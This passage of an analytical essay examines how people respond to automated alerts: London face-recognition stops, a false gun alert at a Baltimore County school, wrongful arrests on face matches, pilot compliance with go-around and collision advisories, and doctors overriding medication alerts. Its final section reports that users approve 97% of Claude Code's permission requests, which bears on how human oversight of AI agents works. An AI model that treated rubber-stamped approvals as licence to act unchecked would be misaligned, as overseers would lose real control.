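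The arithmetic gives this defence some support. If about a fifth of alerts are right, acting at once is better when delaying on a true alert does more than four times as much harm as a mistaken stop. Asking someone for a driving licence is a small harm, and letting a person wanted for a violent offence get away in Leicester Square could easily be more than four times worse. The identity checks also worked, in that they established that none of the 14 wrongly matched people was the person on the watchlist.

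Many stops were more than a polite question, as the schoolboy's certainly was, and this weakens the defence. Some people in Romford refused to give fingerprints in the street, and officers could then arrest them and take them to a police station for further checks. One man at Stratford had to account for himself twice within minutes, first because of how he reacted to a knife detector and then because of a false match. Such cases raise the harm of a mistaken stop, so the harm from delay must also be greater to justify one.

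Officers also heard in the briefings that an alert should never be the sole indicator of suspicion, which is stricter than a rule against treating it as proof of identity. An officer who looks at the same two photographs the software compared, like Detroit's examiners, adds a second opinion but no independent evidence.

Officers in London appear to have followed the rule that they must confirm a person's identity before arresting them as the person on the watchlist. They did not reliably follow the rule that an alert alone is no ground for suspicion. This may be because nobody had specified whether stopping someone counted as acting on suspicion or as resolving it.

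### The London policy in 2026

The counts from 2018 and 2019 come from early tests and are probably a poor guide to how often the force's present system is wrong. The rules have also changed. The current policy dates from September 2024, and the High Court upheld it in April 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026). Police may now use live face recognition only in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where missing people are likely to be, to protect events and sites, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and locations, and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

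Police mistakenly stopped Shaun Thompson, one of the two people who brought the case, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. He says that his bank cards and passport did not convince them and that they threatened to arrest him. If his account is right, his stop cannot be defended as only a check, because a check has to be able to clear the person.

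Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where, when and against whom to use the technology. The judges disagreed and found "clear, interlocking and cumulative constraints". Both claimants said they would appeal.

The case was about decisions that senior officers make days before anyone walks past a camera. It did not examine how officers treat an alert in the seconds after it arrives, which is when the presumption to intervene arose in 2018 and 2019. Even if a force followed every rule about watchlists and locations, its street officers could still act before the control room had reached a decision.

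### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert software, which searches images from existing security cameras for guns. The Banner reports that the system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of those alerts required a call to the police.

Under the written protocol, only trained safety staff validate or cancel an alert, and principals receive it just for awareness. If the staff validate the alert, they notify the police. If they cancel it, principals receive the cancellation and nothing further should happen. The school system expects a worried principal to speak to the central safety staff.

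Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline for the evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system sends an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The director of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety official from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, this officer calls the local precinct. |
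| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

According to the students' later lawsuit, police arrived slightly earlier, and six cars were around the students by 7:21 (The Baltimore Focal, *Lawsuit*, 2026). The suit says eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four teenagers who were waiting for a ride home from football practice. One of them, Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of chips.

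The protocol's image review worked well. Three people looked at the picture and reached the right answer within two minutes. The principal acted eleven minutes later, rather than within seconds under a countdown, and so had enough time to learn that the alert was false, but did not have the information or did not notice it.

The message also changed as it was passed along. At 7:04 it was an automated alert awaiting review. By 7:23 it was a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which could just as well have come from a witness who had seen a gun. Officers can't follow a rule against acting on an AI flag alone if they don't know they are responding to one. It is unclear how much these officers knew. Simpson (2026), in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the suit's claim that they had not seen the cancellation, but also that one of them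 said after the search, "It's the Omnilert."

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after receiving complaints about the system, and The Banner described the findings in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, the department that sent armed officers. A police official had helped to cancel the alert.

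The cancellation came as a text message, which someone who had opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could easily overlook. Careful overseers are especially at risk of missing it, because a good response rule requires them to look closely at the evidence before acting, and the picture then fills the screen when the correction arrives.

The investigators could not confirm how well the school system had trained its staff. They heard that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but nobody produced attendance records. There had been few meetings about the alerts and no individual training, so it is uncertain whether the principal had ever learned, let alone accepted, that principals received alerts only for awareness.

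The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all its administrators and police partners. Retraining helps people who didn't know the protocol or had forgotten it, but it does much less for someone who knows it and hasn't seen the cancellation. The switch to the app addresses that problem.

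The investigators also found no bias in the alert, which they attributed to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than the bag. Allen's grandfather disagreed and asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the students, who are Black, had been white. His question is about how the principal responded to the alert, which a finding about the software doesn't cover.

### What the principal saw

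All accounts agree that the principal reported an alert that the safety staff had already cancelled. They differ on why.

The school system says the principal did not know about the cancellation. According to the principal's account to the inspector general, the alert arrived as a text, and the principal opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who said they had cleared the school grounds.

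If that is accurate, the principal knew whom to ask and tried to, and the failure lies in the published protocol, which doesn't cover what to do when the safety staff can't be reached. But the account doesn't give the time of the attempt, and an unanswered call would explain the principal's decision to contact the resource officer if it was made at 7:15 but not if it was made at 7:20.

The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, describes the same event less charitably. It stresses that the safety department had followed protocol by not calling the police and that the principal then "independently contacted" the resource officer. In the lawsuit, the students allege that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation or checked whether the alert was still active before sending the resource officer a screenshot.

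Both sides could be right about the facts. Someone who has not noticed a cancellation will not acknowledge it or see a reason to check whether the alert is still active. The remaining dispute is whether the principal should have checked anyway. Phone records and message logs could show when the principal opened each message and called the safety staff.

The suit also quotes a text message that the principal sent to staff afterwards: "SRO had patrol car roll through. It was a bag of chips." The students' lawyers say the message made light of what happened. It may also show what the principal thought the call would lead to. If the principal expected one patrol car to drive past, passing on the alert would have seemed like a request for a check, much as a stop may have seemed to officers in London. Each person in the chain could have seen their own step as a modest precaution, even though the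 steps together led to police drawing their guns.

### The lawsuit

Four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on November 17, 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. No court has yet tested the students' allegations. Omnilert, the police and the school system declined to comment on the suit. In the days after the incident, Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed (Baltimore Sun, 2025).

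*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Taken literally, that conflicts with the written protocol, under which three people cancelled the alert. The complaint also alleges, more specifically, that gaps in the procedures for passing on a cancellation and acting on it let an armed response go ahead, which is harder to answer. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

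The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the civil rights group representing the students, makes two other allegations that bear on why the alert was persuasive. On its page *Omnilert*, it alleges that the company's human reviewers looked at the alert, missed the error and sent it on. In its press release *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), it alleges that the alert put the probability of a gun at 90%.

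The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the system's record. If fewer than 1% of alerts justified calling the police, an alert marked 90% was still far more likely to be false than true, unless such alerts were much more reliable than the rest. By the earlier break-even rule, acting at once on a typical alert would make sense only if a short delay did about 99 times as much harm as sending armed police to an innocent student. To a recipient who believed the 90% figure, waiting would have seemed reckless, as it did to the overseer described earlier.

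### Many people who can act and nobody who can stop them

In both places, one person who accepted an alert could start a response even if someone else had rejected it. Staff in the London control room could reject a match, but their decision did not bind an officer who had the same alert on a handheld device. At Kenwood, the cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert's system, but someone with a screenshot could still make a phone call. No technical block prevented the police from sending officers to a cancelled alert.

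With this structure, the risk of a mistaken response grows with the number of recipients. If each of n people wrongly acts on a false alert with probability q, and they decide independently, then

P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of the 15 recipients at Kenwood independently has a 5% chance (q) of responding to a false alert, the chance that at least one of them responds is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

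The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure must be far lower. The school system has received thousands of alerts, nearly all of which needed no police, and this is the only one publicly known to have ended with armed officers and handcuffed students. If there had been 2,000 such alerts, each with 15 recipients, one mistaken response would correspond to a q of about 1 in 30,000. People may have kept the rule almost every time, but they had so many opportunities to break it that a mistake still occurred.

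Real recipients also don't decide independently. They all see the same picture, so their judgments of it tend to agree. Suppose that nine in ten false alerts show something clearly harmless, and each recipient wrongly acts on 1% of them, while the other tenth show something that resembles a gun, and each recipient acts on 41% of them. Each recipient still acts on 5% of false alerts on average, but the chance that at least one of 15 people acts on a given false alert falls to about 23%, from 54% if they decided independently. If all 15 always made the same decision, it would be 5%. Even so, when the image does resemble a gun, somebody will almost certainly act.

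People also respond to one another. A cancellation should make everyone who sees it less likely to act, but one hidden behind an enlarged picture doesn't protect anyone looking at the picture. Some recipients may do nothing because they assume a colleague is dealing with the alert, while others act because a colleague already has. At Kenwood, the resource officer and the precinct responded to the principal and to each other instead of each judging the alert afresh, so a single mistake led all of them to act.

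Alerting several people helps because one person may be asleep, busy or in a meeting when a real gun appears, but the benefit shrinks quickly as recipients are added. If each recipient would respond to a real threat 80% of the time, independently of the others, one recipient would miss 20% of threats, and three would all miss the same threat only 0.8% of the time. Going from three recipients to 15 can therefore prevent misses in at most another 0.8% of threats. If each recipient has a 5% chance (q) of responding to a false alert, the same change raises the chance of a mistaken response from 14% to 54%. The school system already had three people reviewing the Kenwood alert, and those three judged it correctly.

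## Arrests made on a face match alone despite written policy

The London officers had seconds to judge an alert and the Kenwood principal had minutes, but a detective who runs a picture of an unknown suspect through face recognition usually has weeks. A rule requiring restraint ought to be easier to follow with that much time. Detectives also have to write down their grounds for an arrest, which sometimes lets outsiders check whether they followed the rule.

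### Fifteen departments out of 23

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face recognition match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper identified 75 US departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match, so the 15 are out of the remaining 23.

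This establishes that officers break the rule in many places, but not how often they keep it. A single uncorroborated arrest puts a department among the 15, whether it has made five arrests after a match or five hundred. If each department made m such arrests, and officers broke the rule in a share b of them, independently each time, then

share of departments with at least one breach = 1 − (1 − b)ᵐ

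The Post's share is 15 out of 23, or 65%. A breach rate of about 2% would produce that share if each department made 50 arrests, but the rate would have to be about 19% if each made five.

Missing and unclear records make the share of departments that broke the rule more uncertain. The share would be 38% (15 of 40) if all 17 departments with unclear records had kept the rule, and 80% if all 17 had broken it. The 35 departments that shared nothing could have followed the rule better or worse than the rest.

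Researchers can't get the true rate from arrest files either. If a detective gets a match, finds no other evidence against the person and moves on, the detective has followed the rule, but no arrest file will record it. Researchers would need a log of every search. Under the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy, agencies keep records of all face-recognition examinations, so departments that follow it should have such a log. But The Post found that few departments keep records of their use of the technology.

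An uncorroborated arrest can still be of the right person. The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests that followed a face match, and Yu and Wessler later counted fourteen in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Both figures are minimums, because police seldom disclose that they used the software. When the Post published its review, only seven states had laws that explicitly required them to do so.

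### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. The attack left Feldman with a brain injury and almost no memory of it. Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, studied the video, canvassed homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman. Months later, according to the Post, Shute uploaded a still from the video to a face-recognition program. The program's manual called for a high-quality image, but the still was blurry, and the attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old with no apparent link to the scene.

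A face-matching program looks for the closest faces in its gallery, so it can return candidates even if the culprit's photo isn't in it. Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, called the program "a search engine that is determined to give you a result". The St. Louis gallery held more than 250,000 mug shots. Gatlin's was among them because police had arrested him before, for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors later dropped.

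The city's policy warned that face recognition results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", so officers needed other evidence. In August 2021, they showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept this, and Feldman then brought Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which of the two men it was. Matthew Welle, a city detective, asked him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing, and encouraged him to use his hands to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman chose Gatlin, and Welle said "Okay!" and had him sign.

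Police filed their complaint within a week, with no other evidence. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024, a judge watched body-camera footage of the lineup and barred the identification from court. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

The file also held a signed identification, so on paper the match was not the sole basis for the arrest. The detectives may have thought this satisfied the policy. A rule against using a match as the "sole basis" makes this mistake easy, because almost anything added to the file satisfies it.

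When Lima later asked in court whether Shute considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect, Shute said, "I do not." The pilots who shut down a healthy engine gave a similar answer on their questionnaire, though a witness facing a defense lawyer has even more reason to give the textbook answer. It is also unclear whether Shute had ever accepted the rule, because the Post quotes the city's policy and Shute worked for the county.

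Officers may arrest someone on a face match alone even when their agency has agreed in writing to verify matches. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) describes a Louisiana agency that signed a contract with the software company Clearview AI under which officers "must conduct further research" to verify identities. Its officers relied on a match alone, and Randal Quran Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

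### Why a lineup cannot confirm a match

Welle's prompting made Gatlin's lineup worse, but even a properly run lineup would have been weak evidence, because a witness may respond to the same resemblance that the software found. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that a lineup built around a match may in effect "trick" the witness into picking the person the software matched.

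Like any other check, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by P(pick | guilty) ÷ P(pick | innocent). Suppose a match has a 30% chance of being right, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. Suppose also that when the culprit is absent from a six-person lineup, witnesses usually pick somebody 40% of the time. If the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, he receives a sixth of those mistaken picks. If software chose him for his resemblance, he might receive three-quarters of them. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the resemblance:

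| The innocent suspect | Chance that the witness picks him | A pick multiplies the odds by | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the culprit no more than the others do | 6.7% | 9 | 79% |
| Is a lookalike who draws three-quarters of mistaken picks | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Looks so similar that the witness takes him for the culprit | 60% | 1 | 30% |

In the last row, the lineup adds no evidence beyond the match. An officer who reads "match, confirmed by eyewitness" in a file can't tell which row applies.

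Wessler reports that Detroit police arrested three people, Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, after a false face match and a mistaken witness identification in each case. In New Jersey, an officer who had seen a suspect flee said that the man identified by the face match, Nijeer Parks, looked like the person he remembered. Police there also had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that, according to the Post, clearly pointed to someone else, but they arrested Parks anyway.

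A correct face match can still lead police to arrest the wrong person, so corroborating evidence must connect the suspect to the crime as well as to the image. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check, after matching his face to bank footage. Vernau was the man in the footage, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 check, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. A second, independent test of his identity would only have confirmed that he was the man in the clip, whereas the time stamp on the transaction would have cleared him.

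EFF, a digital rights group that wants to ban police use of face recognition, points out that an assistant chief of the same department had told Congress that its officers treated matches "like an anonymous tip". Police in Bristol, Virginia, now describe their own rule in those words.

### Months in which to check

Hurry can't explain these arrests as it might explain a mistake made under a ten-second countdown. Feldman's attackers had been at large for eight months when police showed him the photographs. In Florida, the software flagged Robert Dillon in 2023 as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and police arrested him eight months later, according to News From The States. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* says that the warrant rested on the match and a restaurant employee's pick from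 a lineup.

The ACLU of Florida says that a search of license-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant, that the suspect was a "regular" there, and that police left both facts out of the warrant application. If so, officers had looked for independent evidence, and it counted against the match. A policy that requires only "further investigation" doesn't cover what to do when the evidence contradicts the match. Dillon has sued, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation".

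Two other cases were in the news in September 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville was wrongfully arrested. The arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (102.5 The Bone, 2026) reports that a Tennessee woman is seeking $10 million for the six months she was detained over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, that she did not commit.

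Detectives in such cases may feel a different kind of pressure. After eight months without a suspect, a detective may badly want the match to be right. The Post describes officers arriving at Feldman's building with "a new sense of urgency" once they had a name, and the judge thought the detective had been "over zealous" about solving the crime. Extra time doesn't help much if the detective uses it to build a case against the person the software named.

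Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, lists other possible causes, including trust in computers, poor training, implicit racism and a lack of consequences. Wessler says nobody knows which are responsible. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, so most false matches may be of people in these groups even before any officer makes a decision.

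### Florence, Kentucky

Police in Florence arrested people on uncorroborated matches in four of the cases the Post reviewed. By January 2025, one defendant had pleaded guilty to theft and three cases were pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." Departments elsewhere told the Post that an officer can judge whether two or more photographs show the same person.

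This defense has some merit. An arrest requires probable cause rather than certainty, and police made arrests because someone recognized a face long before they had software. The guilty plea suggests that an uncorroborated match can lead to the right person. Police also credit face recognition with solving difficult cases, including some from the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

Federal investigators in the Capitol cases also gathered phone locations and social media posts, as a corroboration rule would require. An officer who recognizes a neighbor in a video has seen that face many times, but an officer comparing a still with a stranger's mug shot has only the two pictures that the software already compared. People are poor at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike, and the software makes the task harder by picking out the faces they are most likely to confuse.

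One Florence arrest has since reached federal court. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. His case may be one of the three pending at the time of the Post's review, though neither account identifies it as one.

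Osorio alleges in his complaint that a match is only a lead under Florence's policy, and that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, failed to verify Osorio's identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Without such a violation, officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages.

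On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that Kilmer did not have immunity at this stage. Courts generally take a plaintiff's account as true when deciding whether a suit may go ahead, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer had only the match. Other federal courts don't have to follow the ruling.

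The ruling could still lead to more serious consequences for breaking the rule. A template face-recognition policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which Florence may or may not use, limits the penalties for a proven violation to internal discipline or criminal charges. Meredith's ruling rests on the Constitution, so such a clause would not protect a detective from being sued.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. The judge who signs a warrant is supposed to check the detective's reasoning, but can assess only what the application contains. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". But disclosure may not be enough. Wessler describes an Indiana detective who told the court about using Clearview's software to "positively identify" a suspect,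 with no other confirmation, and still got the warrant.

### Detroit before and after the Williams settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in January 2020 and held him overnight before showing him two stills from a shop's surveillance footage. He said, "No, this is not me," according to *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026). A trained state examiner had picked him out of hundreds of possible matches. In a deposition, the examiner praised the likeness in detail, including the thickness of the lips and cheeks.

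Four months before the arrest, Detroit had adopted a policy that stated in capital letters that a match was not a positive identification and required officers to establish any connection to the crime through "further investigation". The arrest alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the policy, because much of the detective work may have predated it. Woodruff's arrest is a clearer test because it came in February 2023, more than three years after the policy took effect. She was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking.

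A lineup is a form of further investigation, so a detective could run one and believe he had followed the policy. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that going straight from a match to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect". The department revised its directive in 2023. In the 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before seeking an arrest warrant for someone the software had identified. This rule is better than requiring "further investigation", as long as "independent" excludes a witness's pick from a lineup built around the match.

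Woodruff's own lawsuit failed. Judge Judith Levy called her arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant, according to Insurance Journal (2025). SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest* reports that the judge found the officer was unaware of the flawed face recognition. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore do little to restrain officers who receive a suspect's name without learning how weak the match was.

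Known wrongful arrests are a poor measure of whether Detroit's new rule works. The city had three in about four years, or 0.75 a year. If they occurred at random at that rate, there would be an e^(−1.5), or about 22%, chance of having none in two years even if officers had changed nothing. The count also omits uncorroborated arrests of guilty people.

An audit of warrant requests would be more informative. For each request that followed a match, the auditor would need to know what other evidence the detective had, when the detective obtained it, and whether it could have shown that the match was wrong. The audit should include requests that supervisors or prosecutors refused, because in those cases the detective may have broken the rule and someone else enforced it.

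## Compliance records from cockpits, hospitals and AI agents

Aviation and medicine already have something close to the audit Detroit would need. Radar, flight recorders and prescribing software log the occasions when a rule applied, including those when people followed it, so researchers can calculate how often people comply. Most of the rules in these records are response rules, and compliance ranges from about 3% to nearly 100%.

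### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Airlines require a landing approach to be "stable" by a set height, typically 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. By then the aircraft must be on the right path, set up for landing, and not flying too fast or sinking too quickly. If it fails any of these tests, the crew must "go around", which means climbing away and trying again.

Flight crews hardly ever follow the rule to abandon a landing, or "go around", when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, puts compliance at about 3%. Since 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, only about 1 approach in 900 ends in a go-around that the rule required. The true compliance rate may be lower, because most airlines' policies require a go-around when an approach breaks a single limit, but organizations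 that track compliance said their systems report only approaches that break more than one. A couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%, so it is possible for crews to follow the rule.

To find out why crews land anyway, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. Those who had both landed from one and gone around in the previous five years were randomly assigned one of the two events to describe. Pilots describing a go-around said the situation had seemed riskier and less manageable, with an average rating of 4.20 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those describing a landing.

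Because chance determined which event each pilot described, the difference can't come from comparing cautious pilots with bold ones. But pilots reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, in 20% of the go-arounds and 13% of the landings, so some of the extra risk was real. The events were also about three years old on average, and a pilot who landed safely may remember less danger than there was.

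Forgetting the rule explains only some of the landings, because 46% of these pilots said the crew had discussed going around. Like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator, many later regretted their decision. When asked whether they should have decided differently, they averaged 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 for pilots who had gone around.

Pilots who landed when the rules called for a go-around had reasons to do so. Most rated the landing as normal, and going around is also risky. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Pilots also thought the official criteria were unrealistic, and people who often think a rule is wrong get used to breaking it. Blajev and Curtis partly agree with the pilots, accepting that the existing guidelines may require go-arounds from approaches with very little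 risk.

Crews seem more likely to go around when somebody speaks up. In the survey, 56% of pilots who went around recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Blajev and Curtis think the most effective single measure could be an automated alert that the approach is unstable. At present, pilots often have to notice this themselves while busy landing.

### Collision warnings that outrank the controller

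Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS first gives a general warning and then a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as climb, descend or level off. Pilots should begin to respond within five seconds. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, is to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction.

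The rule used to be less clear. In July 2002, a cargo jet and a charter plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the charter crew to descend, but their TCAS advisory was to climb, and the cargo crew's was to descend. The charter crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people (Fortune, 2015). International rules now give the TCAS advisory priority over the controller's instruction.

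Pilots still often respond incorrectly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a study for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace to examine 1,176 first collision-avoidance advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Of those that could be assessed at the eight-second mark, pilots had correctly followed only 38% by the strict industry standard, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one advised.

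Pilots cannot always meet that standard. An aircraft in level flight that receives an instruction to descend needs about 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required rate of 1,500 feet per minute. Adding five seconds for the pilot to react brings the total to 8.1 seconds, just too late to count. An aircraft that was climbing fast when told to level off may still be climbing at eight seconds, and so count as "opposite", even though the pilot is already slowing the climb.

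Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. It gives a much better picture:

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

By the second method, pilots moved the aircraft the right way in 90% of cases, but often not firmly enough. An earlier Eurocontrol study found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, and 36% failed to do so for follow-up alarms, according to Fortune. The rates depend so heavily on the method that nobody can tell from them whether compliance has improved.

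By the second method, pilots followed about two-thirds of the instructions to level off, but only 30% of those to climb and 34% of those to descend. Crews in level flight did worst, correctly following just two of the 38 instructions to climb or descend and not responding to 24. One possible reason is that a level aircraft is usually at an altitude the controller has assigned, which the crew must leave to comply.

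Pilots may ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft and judge it harmless. Judging this by sight is easier at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but compliance with climb instructions was also poor above 29,000 feet. Gaps in training may contribute. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers some of the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time.

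Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the advisory automatically, partly because it worried that pilots would respond slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. This should fix weak responses in particular, but the Eurocontrol study can't confirm it because it included neither aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between the 13 groups of aircraft they compared.

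### Medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an excessive dose. The doctor can usually override the warning. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff received 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them.

Override rates at other hospitals vary widely, even within one country. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, reports override rates of 22% in emergency care, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients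 in a sample of 46,212 alerts. Many of those alerts concerned excessive single doses, which a doctor can correct by changing a number.

A doctor may override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did, they followed the advice in about 60% of overrides, though a doctor in a hurry may give whatever reason closes the alert.

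Someone has to review the patients' cases to know how many overrides were mistakes. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system were correct in content, but many did not matter for the patient. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, describes a medical center whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers there judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant.

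Even that wouldn't justify overriding 98% of alerts. If 8 of every 100 alerts matter and doctors accept only two of the 100, they override at least six of the eight that matter, or 75%, even though nearly all their overrides are correct. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different hospitals.

#### Alert fatigue

"Alert fatigue" is the usual name for this loss of attention after too many unhelpful alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians might have too much work and too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitized to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. Clinicians accepted fewer alerts when they received more of them, particularly repeats about the same patient, but their acceptance of a newly introduced alert did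 not fall over time. These results favor the overload explanation, and if it is right, removing useless alerts should help more than redesigning familiar ones to look new. The medical center with 48 alerts per admission cut their number by 75%, and acceptance improved.

Doctors are also selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes could make certain common painkillers riskier. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. They apparently used what they knew about the patient, although having taken a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe.

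The seriousness of the alert also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. Reminders, the lowest level, stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54% and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. The hospital reserved the higher levels for certain kinds of problem, so part of this difference probably comes from the prescriptions themselves.

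### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI coding agent writes software and can run commands on its user's computer. It may ask the user for permission before doing something that could cause damage, such as deleting files. The user is then an overseer, and the request is an alert.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. It published the figure to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in making human review look weak.

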